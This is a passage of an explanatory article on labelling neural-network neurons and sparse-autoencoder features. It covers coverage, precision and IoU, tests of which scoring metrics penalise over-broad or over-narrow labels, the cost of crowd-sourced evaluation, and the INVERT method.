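# Choosing Between Broader and Narrower Descriptions of a Learned Feature

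## What makes one description broader or narrower than another

Feature labelling means describing in a few words what makes one part of a neural network respond. A part that responds most strongly to photographs of dogs might get the label "dog", "pet" or "animal". All three fit the photographs, but they lead to different predictions about photographs of cats or horses. The choice comes up in both image models and language models. It matters in safety audits, where an auditor may rely on a label such as "deception" after reading only a few of the texts it is based on.

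### Neurons, features and their labels

A neuron is a single unit of a neural network. For each input it produces a number, called its activation, and it fires when that number exceeds some threshold. Many neurons respond to a mixture of things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions one in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own combination of neurons. Any one neuron is then part of several combinations.

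Researchers therefore often label features instead. A feature is a direction in the network's internal activity, that is, a particular combination of neurons, which they treat as one unit of meaning. They usually find features with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that learns to rebuild the original network's activity x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here b is a constant, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ(x) is its activation on the input. Training penalises both errors in the rebuilt activity and feature activation, so most features stay at zero on any one input. The full set of features is the autoencoder's dictionary. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on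 a given token (a word or piece of a word).

A learned feature has no name, so a labeller collects the inputs that activate it most strongly and asks a person or a language model what they have in common. The survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) credits the automated version of this method to a 2023 project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of an older model, GPT-2 XL. To check a description, researchers usually give it to another language model and test whether that model can predict the feature's activations on new text.

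Some labellers now use more than the top-activating examples. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave the language models that wrote its labels up to ten top-activating examples plus five from each quartile of the feature's nonzero activations. The models had to describe what the examples shared in one sentence, but the procedure didn't specify how general that sentence should be.

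### Descriptions as sets of inputs

Breadth is easy to define if we treat a description as the set of all inputs it covers. Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) treat word meanings this way in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*. A child who hears "dog" as a Dalmatian runs past could take the word to mean Dalmatians, dogs, mammals or animals. These sets are nested, each lying wholly inside the next. Other sets overlap without being nested. For example, "chair" and "wooden thing" both cover wooden chairs, but each also covers objects that the other doesn't. "Dog" and "pet" overlap in the same way, because strays are dogs but not pets, but the examples below count every dog as a pet.

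The inputs on which a feature fires also form a set, and a good label is one whose set nearly coincides with it. Two fractions measure the fit:

- coverage = firing inputs that the description covers ÷ all firing inputs
- precision = firing inputs that the description covers ÷ all inputs that the description covers

Suppose a hypothetical feature fires on all 400 dog pictures in a collection and on nothing else. If the collection holds 2,000 pictures of animals, the label "animal" has a coverage of 100% and a precision of 20%, so it is over-broad. If 20 of the dogs are Dalmatians, "Dalmatian" has a precision of 100% and a coverage of 5%, so it is over-narrow. A label that only partly overlaps with the feature can be both. If 1,000 pictures show outdoor scenes and 100 of those contain a dog, "outdoor scene" has a coverage of 25% and a precision of 10%.

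Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, argue that most real labelling failures occur because a description is too generic or too specific. The label "bird", for example, is too broad for a neuron that fires only on flying birds. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives an example from Neuronpedia, a public website of feature labels, where a feature specific to the programming language Dart was labelled as being about web development instructions. Texts written to match that label did not activate the feature. Another feature was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but fired on the word "Hates" in film titles. The paper calls this label a hallucination, but it is also too broad, because it covers other third-person singular verbs as well as "Hates".

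Both fractions depend on the threshold for firing. Raising the threshold shrinks the set of inputs that count as firing the feature, and a label that was too narrow may then fit. The fractions also depend on the collection of inputs. Adding a thousand pictures of horses would lower the precision of "animal" without changing the feature.

The names of the two fractions vary from paper to paper, partly because, as Oikarinen and colleagues explain, they depend on the task. If the task is to predict the neuron from the description, the share of firing inputs that the description covers is "recall". If the task is to use the neuron as a detector for the concept, that share is "precision" and the other fraction is "recall". Anthropic's researchers use a different pair of terms. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) use one of those terms for a quantity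 they estimate without writing any description.

| Term in the paper | Where | What it refers to | Term used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Oikarinen and colleagues | Share of firing inputs that the description covers | Coverage |
| Specificity | Templeton and colleagues | How reliably the concept is present when the feature fires | Coverage |
| Precision | Oikarinen and colleagues | Share of covered inputs on which the neuron fires | Precision |
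| Sensitivity | Templeton and colleagues | How reliably the feature fires on text that matches the description | Precision |
| Feature sensitivity | Tian and colleagues | Chance that the feature fires on text similar to its activating examples | Precision |
| Coverage | Templeton and colleagues | How many concepts of a family, such as London boroughs, have a feature in the dictionary | None |

"Specificity" is the easiest of these terms to misread. A label can score high on specificity in Anthropic's sense and still be far too general. For example, "animal" would score high as a label for a dog feature, because an animal is reliably present whenever the feature fires.

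### Which inputs can decide

Suppose the candidate descriptions are "dog" and "pet". Both predict that the feature fires on a picture of a dog and doesn't fire on a picture of a bridge. They disagree only about pets that are not dogs, so only inputs such as cats, hamsters or goldfish can distinguish them. In any nested pair, the inputs that distinguish the two descriptions are those that fit the broader one but not the narrower one. When two descriptions only partly overlap, as "chair" and "wooden thing" do, they can be distinguished by inputs that fit either one but not the other, such as metal chairs and wooden tables.

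More examples of dogs would not help to choose between the descriptions, and neither would examples of bridges. Random inputs on which the feature doesn't fire are therefore of limited use as a test, because in a large and varied collection most of them fall outside every plausible description. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* adds a harder set of up to 50 inputs on which the feature doesn't fire but a feature with a similar direction does. These are more likely to be near-miss counterexamples, which resemble the inputs that activate the feature.

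Templeton and colleagues chose inputs by hand to test how broadly to describe one feature in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature fired on a misspelt variable, "rihgt", in a short Python function. To test whether it was specific to Python, they tried similar bugs in C and Scheme, and it fired on those too. To test whether it responded to typos in general, they tried misspellings in English prose, and it did not fire. These results fit "typo in code", but the feature also fired on a division by zero and on invalid input to a function, neither of which is a typo. They concluded that it represents a broad variety of errors in code. They had not shown that it fires on all such errors, and they suspected that other features represent other kinds, so "code error" may still be too broad.

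A person learning a word can rule out a meaning from one negative example. In Xu and Tenenbaum's model, a Labrador that is not a "fep" (an invented word) rules out every meaning that includes Labradors. One example that doesn't activate a feature is weaker evidence against a description, because the feature may fail to activate on some members of a class that it otherwise responds to.

### The size principle and its limit

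Children seldom hear what a word does not mean, yet they learn roughly how broad its meaning is from a few positive examples. Xu and Tenenbaum explain this with the size principle. Suppose someone points to four Dalmatians in turn and calls each one a "fep". The word could mean any dog, but then it would be a suspicious coincidence that all four examples were Dalmatians.

In the model, a learner weighs each candidate meaning h by its prior probability, which is how plausible it was before any examples, multiplied by the probability of the examples X if h is correct. With n examples drawn at random from the things the word applies to,

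p(X | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

as long as every example falls under h. If any example falls outside h, the probability is zero. Small sets therefore gain on large ones, and the advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

If dogs make up a quarter of all pets, the chance that ten randomly drawn pets are all dogs is (1/4)¹⁰, or about one in a million. Drawing ten dogs therefore raises the odds of "dog" over "pet" by a factor of about a million. A learner who initially thought "pet" a hundred times more plausible would end up favouring "dog" by about ten thousand to one. The prior is still needed because size alone would always favour the smallest possible set, which contains only those ten animals. Xu and Tenenbaum point out that a learner can generalise only by giving most such arbitrary sets little or no prior probability.

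All of this assumes that the examples are drawn at random. Xu and Tenenbaum describe an experiment that removed this assumption but kept the examples essentially the same. In one condition, the experimenter pointed to three very similar objects and called each one a fep, and both children and adults took the word narrowly. In the other, the experimenter named only one object, and the learner had to pick out two more feps. Children got a sticker if both were right, so they had good reason to choose objects just like the first, and their choices could reveal little about how far the word extended. Learners in this condition took the word more broadly. When the examples do not depend on the word's meaning, the formula above no longer applies. Every candidate consistent with the examples gets the same likelihood, so further consistent examples do not narrow the choice.

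Top-activating examples are not a random sample, because the labeller picks them by rank. Imagine a feature that fires on 100,000 pictures of pets, a quarter of them dogs, and fires somewhat harder on dogs than on other pets. Its ten strongest activations could easily all be on dogs, as they would be for a feature that fires only on dogs. If the ten pictures were drawn at random, getting all dogs would be about a million times more likely with the dog-only feature than with the pet feature. When the pictures are picked by rank, that ratio falls to near one, and looking at the top hundred may not help.

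The ranking also depends on which collection the labeller searches. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined a single neuron in the final layer of BERT, an early language model. The sentences that activated it most looked coherent within each dataset, but the apparent pattern differed between datasets. In one dataset they seemed to concern song titles. In 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia they had nothing to do with song titles, and in a collection of books they suggested a third pattern.

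Showing examples from every quartile of activation partly solves this problem, since the weaker quartiles may contain the cats that the top ten leave out. It helps less when two properties occur together. If a feature's strongest pictures all show dogs on grass, a weakly activating picture of a car park does not reveal whether the dog or the grass matters. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) argues that low-activation images cannot directly separate such confounded features, and instead changes the feature's activation artificially and reconstructs the image. When a language model had to predict which of two held-out images would activate a feature more, adding these reconstructions to the strong and weak examples improved its accuracy in seven of eight settings.

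Labels based on ranked examples are sometimes too narrow, but Feldhus and Kopf report that language models also often write overly broad summaries. Tian and colleagues ran into the same problem when they asked a language model to write new texts that would activate a given feature. The new texts were less likely to activate the feature when the prompt included an automatic description along with the activating examples. Based on the samples they inspected, Tian and colleagues attributed this to descriptions that were too general and imprecise.

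### Three faults behind a poor fit

A label may fit badly because the labeller chose the wrong words, even though the feature fires on a class that people can name. The web development label is an example, and changing it to "Dart" fixes it. Some information is also likely to be lost whenever a sentence replaces examples. In *From Activation to Intervention*, the model made better predictions when shown the images that most strongly activated a feature than when given the text description it had written from such images.

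Another fault is that the neuron or feature responds to several unrelated things. Oikarinen and colleagues treat such a unit as an "or" of concepts, for example "cat face or car front". "Cat face" alone is then too narrow, and any single class that includes both will also include many other things. Bricken and colleagues use a small calculation to show why training can favour such mixtures. Four kinds of input, A to D, are equally common, and each is followed by a different word. The model has one neuron, which either fires or does not. If it fires only on A, the model gets A right and must guess among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.8. If it fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two words, and the average loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.7.

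A feature may also match no natural concept. It may respond to a graphical pattern that has no name, or fire on an arbitrary part of a class but not the rest. Autoencoder features are learned approximations of the model's activity rather than parts of the model itself, so a gap in what one fires on may come from the autoencoder's training.

Tian and colleagues point out that a low precision score does not show whether the problem lies in the description's wording or in the feature. The texts on which the feature does not fire are more informative. If it fires on web development texts about Dart but not on those about any other language, the non-firing texts have something in common and a better label exists. If a reader cannot tell the non-firing texts from the firing ones, rewording is unlikely to help. Tian and colleagues designed their method for this second case. They leave out the description,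 have a language model write new texts that resemble a feature's activating examples, and count how often the feature fires on them.

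## The pets neuron: which scores can tell a right label from a broader or narrower one

A researcher with several candidate labels for a neuron needs a score to choose between them. Published studies use many different scores, often without explaining why, and some of these scores don't change when a much broader label replaces the right one. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores, most of them from earlier studies, to see which ones fall when a label becomes too broad or too narrow.

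All 18 scores compare two lists of numbers over the same inputs. One list holds the neuron's activation a on each input. The other holds a label c for each input, which is 1 if the description applies, 0 if it doesn't, or a probability in between. The labels can come from an existing dataset, from human raters or from another model. Many of the scores also need a firing threshold, such as the top 5% of activations.

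### Six pictures and four labels

Their worked example uses six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A hypothetical neuron fires on both dogs and the cat and on nothing else, so the right label is "pet". For any label, each picture falls into one of four groups:

- TP (true positives): the label covers the picture and the neuron fires
- FP (false positives): the label covers the picture but the neuron doesn't fire
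- FN (false negatives): the neuron fires but the label doesn't cover the picture
- TN (true negatives): the label doesn't cover the picture and the neuron doesn't fire

In these terms, coverage (recall) is TP ÷ (TP + FN) and precision is TP ÷ (TP + FP). A third score is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = TP ÷ (TP + FP + FN)

Intersection over union is the number of pictures that both fit the label and make the neuron fire, divided by the number that do at least one of the two.

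| Label | TP | FP | FN | Coverage | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Coverage is perfect for both "pet" and "animal", and precision is perfect for "dog", "cat" and "pet". Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for every other label. In perhaps the most common human evaluation, raters look at the pictures that activate a neuron most and judge whether the label fits them. This measures only coverage, so "animal" would get a perfect score.

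A low IoU doesn't show whether the label is too broad or too narrow, so a researcher who wants to correct the label still needs coverage and precision separately.

The F1-score combines the same two fractions by taking their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2TP ÷ (2TP + FP + FN) = 2 × IoU ÷ (1 + IoU)

F1 rises whenever IoU rises, so the two always rank a set of labels in the same order.

### Deleting and doubling labels

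Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests that don't require knowing which concepts contain which. Both start from a neuron and the list of 1s and 0s for its correct concept.

The missing-labels test changes each 1 to a 0 with probability ½. About half of the 1s remain, and they represent a description that is too narrow. In the pets example, if the test deletes only the cat's label, the remaining labels match the description "dog".

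The extra-labels test keeps every 1 and changes each 0 to a 1 with probability m ÷ (n − m), where n is the number of inputs and m is the number of 1s. On average, this adds m new 1s and doubles the size of the concept. In the pets example, m is 3 and n is 6, so the probability is 1 and the result is the list for "animal".

A sound score should fall in both tests. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1, counted any drop of more than 0.001 as a fall, and reported the share of neurons for which the score fell. To pass, a score had to fall in both tests for more than 90% of neurons, for both real and simulated neurons.

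The real neurons came from eight settings. Four used neurons from the final layer or a hidden layer of image classifiers trained on the photograph collections ImageNet and Places365. Two used detectors for 112 bird traits, such as wing colour. The last two used the neurons that predict the 500 most common tokens in the language models GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL. For a final-layer neuron, the correct concept is the class or token it predicts. Nobody knows the correct concept for a hidden neuron, so the researchers chose the class label with the highest IoU, which gives IoU and F1 some advantage in the two hidden-layer settings.

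The simulated neurons were ideal, firing on exactly the inputs that the concept covers. They fired at five frequencies, from about half of all inputs down to one in 10,000.

The other scores in the tests are:

- accuracy = (TP + TN) ÷ all inputs
- balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP ÷ (TP + FN) + TN ÷ (TN + FP)]
- inverse balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP ÷ (TP + FP) + TN ÷ (TN + FN)]
- correlation = the average of (a − mean of a) × (c − mean of c), divided by the standard deviations of a and c
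- Spearman correlation = the same formula applied to the ranks of a and c
- cosine similarity = Σac ÷ √(Σa² × Σc²)
- mean activation difference (MAD) = average activation on covered inputs − average activation on the rest
- AUC = the chance that a random firing input has a higher c than a random non-firing one, counting ties as half
- inverse AUC = the chance that a random covered input has a higher activation than a random uncovered one, counting ties as half
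- AUPRC = the area under the curve that plots precision against coverage as the cut-off on c moves from high to low
- inverse AUPRC = the same area with the roles of a and c exchanged
- WPMI = the sum, over firing inputs, of log c − λ × log(mean of c), where the researcher chooses λ

The table shows the percentage of neurons for which each score fell. "T&R" marks a version whose sample is half top-activating and half random inputs.

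| Score | Missing labels, real neurons | Missing labels, ideal neurons | Extra labels, real neurons | Extra labels, ideal neurons | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4 | 100 | 99.9 | 100 | Passes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5 | 100 | 99.3 | 100 | Passes |
| AUPRC | 95.6 | 100 | 99.5 | 100 | Passes |
| F1 | 93.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | Passes |
| IoU | 93.6 | 100 | 99.8 | 100 | Passes |
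| Coverage (recall) | 98.7 | 100 | 0 | 0 | Favours broad labels |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7 | 100 | 53.7 | 60.0 | Favours broad labels |
| AUC | 95.0 | 100 | 59.2 | 60.0 | Favours broad labels |
| Correlation (T&R) | 87.8 | 100 | 60.3 | 43.6 | Favours broad labels |
| Precision | 45.7 | 0 | 99.8 | 100 | Favours narrow labels |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 64.2 | 60.0 | 99.5 | 100 | Favours narrow labels |
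| Inverse AUC | 52.8 | 60.0 | 100 | 100 | Favours narrow labels |
| MAD | 59.8 | 60.0 | 99.3 | 100 | Favours narrow labels |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 60.0 | 70.4 | 69.7 | Fails both tests |
| Spearman correlation | 64.1 | 67.2 | 49.2 | 44.1 | Fails both tests |
| Spearman correlation (T&R) | 80.0 | 100 | 59.8 | 19.7 | Fails both tests |
| WPMI | 95.9 | 100 | 58.8 | 100 | Borderline |
| Inverse AUPRC | 99.2 | 100 | 95.6 | 89.5 | Borderline |

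Coverage never falls in the extra-labels test, because firing inputs that were already covered stay covered when labels are added. In the missing-labels test, precision falls for about half of the real neurons, but only by chance, because deleting labels at random barely changes the proportion of covered inputs that fire. Inverse AUC, the score used by INVERT (a method that labels image neurons from a concept hierarchy), shares precision's bias towards narrow labels. WPMI passes with some values of λ but not others, and inverse AUPRC fails only on ideal neurons that fire on about half of all inputs.

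The 90% rule applies to averages over the settings, which hide one poor result. On the final layer of the Places365 classifier, F1 and IoU fell for only 56.8% of neurons in the missing-labels test, and AUPRC fell for 84.4%. One possible cause is a strict firing threshold. Suppose a concept covers 1,000 pictures and the neuron fires on 10 of them. IoU is 10 ÷ 1,000, or 0.0100. If the test deletes half the labels, including 5 of the 10 where the neuron fires, IoU becomes 5 ÷ 505, or 0.0099, which is too small a drop to count. IoU may therefore be a poor guide to breadth when the neuron fires on only a small part of every candidate concept, although its low value still indicates a bad fit.

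### Why rare features cause most failures

Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 100,000 inputs. A broad label covers those 100 inputs and 100 others, while a narrow label covers only 50 of the 100. The right label would score 1 on every measure in this table:

| Score | Broad label | Narrow label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 0.9995 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9995 | 0.75 |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9997 |
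| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The broad label has an accuracy of 0.999 even though the feature doesn't fire on half of the inputs it covers. Accuracy is this high because the 99,800 inputs that neither fit the label nor make the feature fire all count as correct. Balanced accuracy gives firing and non-firing inputs equal weight, but it drops by only 0.0005 because the 100 wrongly covered inputs are just 0.1% of the 99,900 on which the feature doesn't fire. F1 and IoU ignore true negatives, so they drop much further, to 0.67 and 0.5.

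The problem disappears when the feature is common. If the feature fires on 40,000 of the 100,000 inputs and the broad label covers those and 40,000 others, accuracy is 0.6 and balanced accuracy is 0.67. If an ideal neuron fires on a share γ of the inputs, a label that covers those inputs and as many others lowers accuracy by γ and balanced accuracy by γ ÷ (2 − 2γ). Both drops shrink towards zero as the neuron fires less often, while F1 always drops by ⅓ and IoU by ½.

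The real neurons follow the same pattern. In the extra-labels test, balanced accuracy fell for every neuron in both bird settings, where each trait appears in at least 5% of pictures. On ImageNet, where each class appears in only 0.1% of pictures, it fell for 24% of final-layer neurons and 21% of hidden ones. A cut-off smaller than 0.001 would let some failing scores pass at these frequencies, but they would fail again on rarer neurons. This matters especially for sparse autoencoders, because their features rarely fire.

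### Samples that hide one kind of error

Labelling a whole dataset takes a lot of work, so researchers often compute correlation on a small sample that is half top-activating inputs and half random ones. The 2023 project in which GPT-4 described neurons scored its descriptions this way. Bricken et al. and Templeton et al. used a rank-based version. Correlation passes both tests on a full dataset but fails the extra-labels test on such a sample.

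Oikarinen and colleagues drew 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. For the rare feature above, the broad label is wrong on 100 of 100,000 inputs, so each random draw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting one, and all 25 miss about 97.5% of the time. When they all miss, and the top-activating half contains only firing inputs, the broad label agrees with the right label on the whole sample and gets the same correlation. In the simulation with ideal neurons that fire on 0.1% of inputs, the score fell in only 2.7% of runs. A narrow label does much worse because it leaves out about half of the top-activating inputs. Correlation on this kind of sample therefore behaves much like coverage.

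This also explains why an audit of GPT-4's explanations found fairly low F1-scores for descriptions with very high correlations. Weighting the inputs to undo the oversampling would remove the bias, but it would not make 25 random inputs more likely to include a near-miss counterexample.

Generated inputs create the opposite bias. Suppose a researcher generates pictures of pets, labels them 1, and labels every picture in an existing dataset 0. Some of the dataset's pictures will also show pets, so their correct labels will be missing. Studies that use generated inputs mostly rely on scores such as inverse AUC and MAD, which missing labels barely affect. For the same reason, those scores do not penalise a label that is too narrow. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest measuring precision on generated inputs and coverage on existing ones, then combining them into F1.

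Scores for language model features differ in a similar way. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which proposes a structured language for feature descriptions, compares two kinds of score. For a discrimination (or detection) score, an evaluator model is given a mix of activating and random texts and judges which ones match the description. Slightly broad descriptions do well, because random texts seldom match the part that is too broad. For a generation score, the evaluator writes new texts from the description, and the researcher checks whether the feature fires on them. Over-broad descriptions do badly on this score, but slightly narrow ones do well. A label tested only by discrimination may therefore be too broad, and one tested only by generation may be too narrow.

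### Neurons with a known concept and real superclasses

A score that passes the two tests responds to random damage to the labels. Oikarinen and colleagues also checked whether each score picks out the right concept from a list of real candidates. They took neurons with a known concept, scored every neuron against every concept in the list, and measured how consistently the correct pairs ranked above the incorrect ones. A perfect ordering gets 1 and random guessing gets close to 0. They used 5% of the neurons to choose thresholds and the rest for the results.

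Two of the ten settings are natural to compare. One uses 1,000 ImageNet classes and the neurons that predict them. The other adds 400 broader classes, each with its own neuron, so many of the candidates are nested.

| Score | 1,000 classes | With 400 broader classes | Average of all ten settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.9998 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.9998 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
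| AUPRC | 0.9989 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.9989 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Precision | 0.9989 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.9989 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Correlation (T&R) | 0.9993 | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| Coverage (recall) | 0.9989 | 0.08 | 0.67 |

Almost any of these scores works when no candidate contains another. When candidates are nested, the result for coverage falls from 0.9989 to 0.08, because a neuron for one breed of dog gets as high a score for "dog" as for the breed. The result for precision falls much less, probably because only the 400 broader neurons have narrower candidates in the list, while most of the 1,000 original neurons have broader ones.

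Correlation did best overall, and scores that use the strength of activation generally did better than those that reduce it to yes or no. The averages are less decisive about the two tests, because precision fails the missing-labels test but comes within about 0.01 of F1 and IoU. Most of these neurons are also in a model's final layer, where training ties each one to a known class, so hidden neurons may behave differently.

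A real broader label such as "animal" adds bears and monkeys to "pet", and these resemble pets more than randomly chosen pictures do. To account for this, the researchers replaced the random labels in an appendix with real ones from WordNet, a database that arranges words into classes and subclasses. They used the smallest class that contains the correct one for 1,000 ImageNet neurons, and the largest subclass of the correct one for 400 broader neurons.

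IoU fell for 99.8% of neurons with real superclasses, compared with 100% for random additions, and for 91.6% with real subclasses, compared with 96.8% for random deletions. Coverage still never fell when the label became broader. The researchers call the results essentially identical, which is true of the scores that pass but not of all the others. Balanced accuracy fell for no neurons with random additions but for 64.5% with real superclasses, while AUC fell for 17.5% and 52.1%, respectively. Real superclasses often more than double the number of labels, which would make the error easier to detect, but both scores are still far below the 90% mark.

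### What a passing score can still miss

Oikarinen and colleagues present their tests as necessary but not sufficient conditions for a good score. Cosine similarity, for example, passes both tests but depends on a neuron's average activation. When they added 1 to every activation of the bird-trait neurons, cosine similarity's result in the known-concept test fell from 0.90 to 0.04, while all the other scores stayed the same. A neuron with a high average activation looks as though it responds to everything, so cosine similarity favours very general labels. The average doesn't matter to how the model works, because the next layer could absorb it into a constant. They instead recommend correlation, which subtracts the average first.

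The tests also treat every label as a yes or a no. Consider two descriptions of one feature, "pets, most strongly dogs" and "pets, most strongly cats". They cover the same pictures, so IoU and F1 are the same for both, but they predict different activations. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, built 80 synthetic features to study this case. Each feature had a high, a middle and a zero level of activation. One explanation stated the levels correctly, and another swapped the high and middle levels without changing which inputs fire. They then counted how often different scoring methods gave the correct explanation a higher score:

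- a ranking test, in which a language model puts three texts in order of activation: 80 of 80
- graded predictions of activation strength: 67 of 80
- yes-or-no methods: at most 22 of 80

The ranking test had a built-in advantage because the swapped explanation differs only in the order of activations. Still, a yes-or-no score can't distinguish the two explanations, no matter how many inputs the researcher labels.

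Even good scores can mislead when the random sample is small. Zhang and Wang give the example of a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about 0.01% of tokens. A sample of 1,000 random tokens has a 90% chance of containing neither. On such a sample, an explanation that mentions only Socrates, or one that is entirely wrong, gets perfect accuracy by predicting that the feature never fires.

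Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out how many inputs each score needs. For scores that are simple proportions, the estimate is within

√(ln(2/δ) ÷ 2m)

of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ, where m is the number of inputs that enter the score's denominator. For accuracy, m is the whole sample. For precision it is only the inputs that the description covers, and for IoU it is the inputs that are covered, firing or both.

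With 10,000 random inputs and δ = 0.05, the margin for accuracy is ±0.014. In the earlier example, where a feature fires on 0.1% of inputs and a broad label covers 0.2%, IoU depends on about 20 inputs and its margin is ±0.30. The right label and the broad one differ by 0.5 in IoU, which is more than its margin, but by only 0.001 in accuracy, which is a fourteenth of its margin. Accuracy also stabilized fastest in the paper's simulations, even though it fails both of the earlier tests.

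Yan and colleagues also propose reporting a set of labels instead of a single one. They draw 100 samples from the original pictures with replacement and run the labelling method on each. They then add labels to the set, most frequent first, until the set accounts for 95 of the 100 runs. If the set contains both "dog" and "pet", a reader can see that the pictures do not determine how broad the label should be. The set is guaranteed to contain the right concept with a certain probability, assuming that this concept is among the candidates and outscores every other candidate by a fixed margin. Nested labels with nearly equal scores make that margin small, which weakens the guarantee.

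### The cost of labelling a whole dataset

Coverage is cheap to measure because raters need to see only the inputs that make the neuron fire. Correlation, F1 and IoU also require labels for inputs on which it doesn't fire. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) estimate that having three paid raters look at every picture in a standard ImageNet test collection costs about $600 for one description of one neuron.

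They cut the cost mainly by choosing which pictures to show. An image model called SigLIP first estimates whether the description fits each picture. The researchers then sample more often the pictures that should affect the correlation most, such as those with a strong activation and a good match to the description. In the calculation, they weight each picture by its probability under uniform sampling divided by its actual probability of selection. The half-top, half-random samples lack this correction. The method needed about one-thirtieth as many pictures as uniform sampling for the same error.

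The other problem is that raters make mistakes. In a trial on the crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, they were wrong about 13% of the time. If a concept appears in 50 of 50,000 pictures, a single rater with this error rate would find about 44 of the 50 and wrongly mark about 6,500 others, making precision and correlation close to useless. The researchers therefore used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior probability that the concept is present. With a prior of 1%, two yes votes raise the probability to only 31%, whereas a majority vote would count the concept as present. When the researchers used SigLIP to set the prior for each picture, they needed about a fifth as many ratings.

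Together, the two changes reduced the price to $0.72 per description, for 90 pictures with two raters each. The expected error was about 12% of the true correlation when using the SigLIP prior and 16% when using a uniform one. A study of 1,000 neuron–description pairs cost $720, while the usual methods would have cost an estimated $108,000 for the same accuracy.

That study compared five labelling methods on 200 neurons from two image models. All had low average correlations, from 0.12 to 0.19. The best method, Linear Explanations, picks the concept that best predicts the whole range of activations. Two methods that use large language models to write descriptions each averaged 0.12. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute this partly to overly specific descriptions, which fit the strongest activations but miss the weaker ones. Feldhus and Kopf report the opposite fault, overly broad summaries,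 so it seems unsafe to assume that a label written by a language model errs in either particular direction.

Linear Explanations also used SigLIP to choose its labels, so the SigLIP prior may have favoured it, but it came first with the uniform prior too. A bias towards simple labels is harder to rule out, because the raters were not experts and may not have known enough about beetles to check a description such as "ground beetle".

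## Image neurons labelled from a concept hierarchy

A score can only rank the labels it is given. If "vehicle" is not among the candidates, a neuron that fires on all vehicles will get another label, such as "truck". An existing concept hierarchy is an easy source of candidates at several levels. Each ImageNet picture is labelled with one WordNet class, such as "garbage truck". WordNet places garbage trucks under trucks, and trucks under motor vehicles, so the same picture also serves as an example of "truck" and "motor vehicle" without being labelled again.

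The approach grew out of two earlier methods for image models. Network Dissection (2017) compares the part of an image where a neuron fires with hand-drawn outlines of objects, and labels the neuron with the single concept that has the highest pixel IoU. In 2020, Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended this to compositional explanations, which join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. A neuron that fires on white cats and on dogs can get the label "(cat AND white) OR dog". Both methods need outlines for every concept, and La Rosa and Gilpin point out in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) that only a few image datasets have them.

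### How INVERT scores and searches

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) introduced INVERT in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. It needs only a label for each whole picture. They used 50,000 ImageNet pictures, 50 from each of 1,000 non-overlapping classes, so each class covers 0.1% of the pictures. They also added 473 broader categories (hypernyms) from WordNet.

INVERT scores each concept with the inverse AUC from the previous section, which Bykov and colleagues simply call AUC. This score favours narrow labels. It is the chance that a random picture of the concept activates the neuron more strongly than a random picture without the concept, so a concept unrelated to the neuron scores about 0.5.

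To build formulas, INVERT uses beam search, which keeps only the best few candidates at each step:

1. Score each of the 1,473 concepts and its negation, and keep the best B.
2. Join each of these B candidates to every concept and every negation, once with AND and once with OR.
3. Score the new formulas and keep the best B.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the formulas contain L concepts.

With B = 3 and L = 3, INVERT scores about 38,000 formulas, whereas there are roughly 100 billion ways to build one with three concepts. The user can also set α, the smallest share of pictures that a label may cover, and INVERT then drops any candidate below it at each step.

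Bykov and colleagues tested INVERT on the output neurons of three ImageNet classifiers, where the correct label is the class each neuron predicts. INVERT gave the correct label for 73% to 87% of neurons, against 19% to 20% for Network Dissection. The comparison is a little unfair to Network Dissection, which had to use rectangular boxes instead of proper outlines. Every correct label was also a single class, so a bias towards narrow labels could not lower the score.

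### Neuron 88 at three levels

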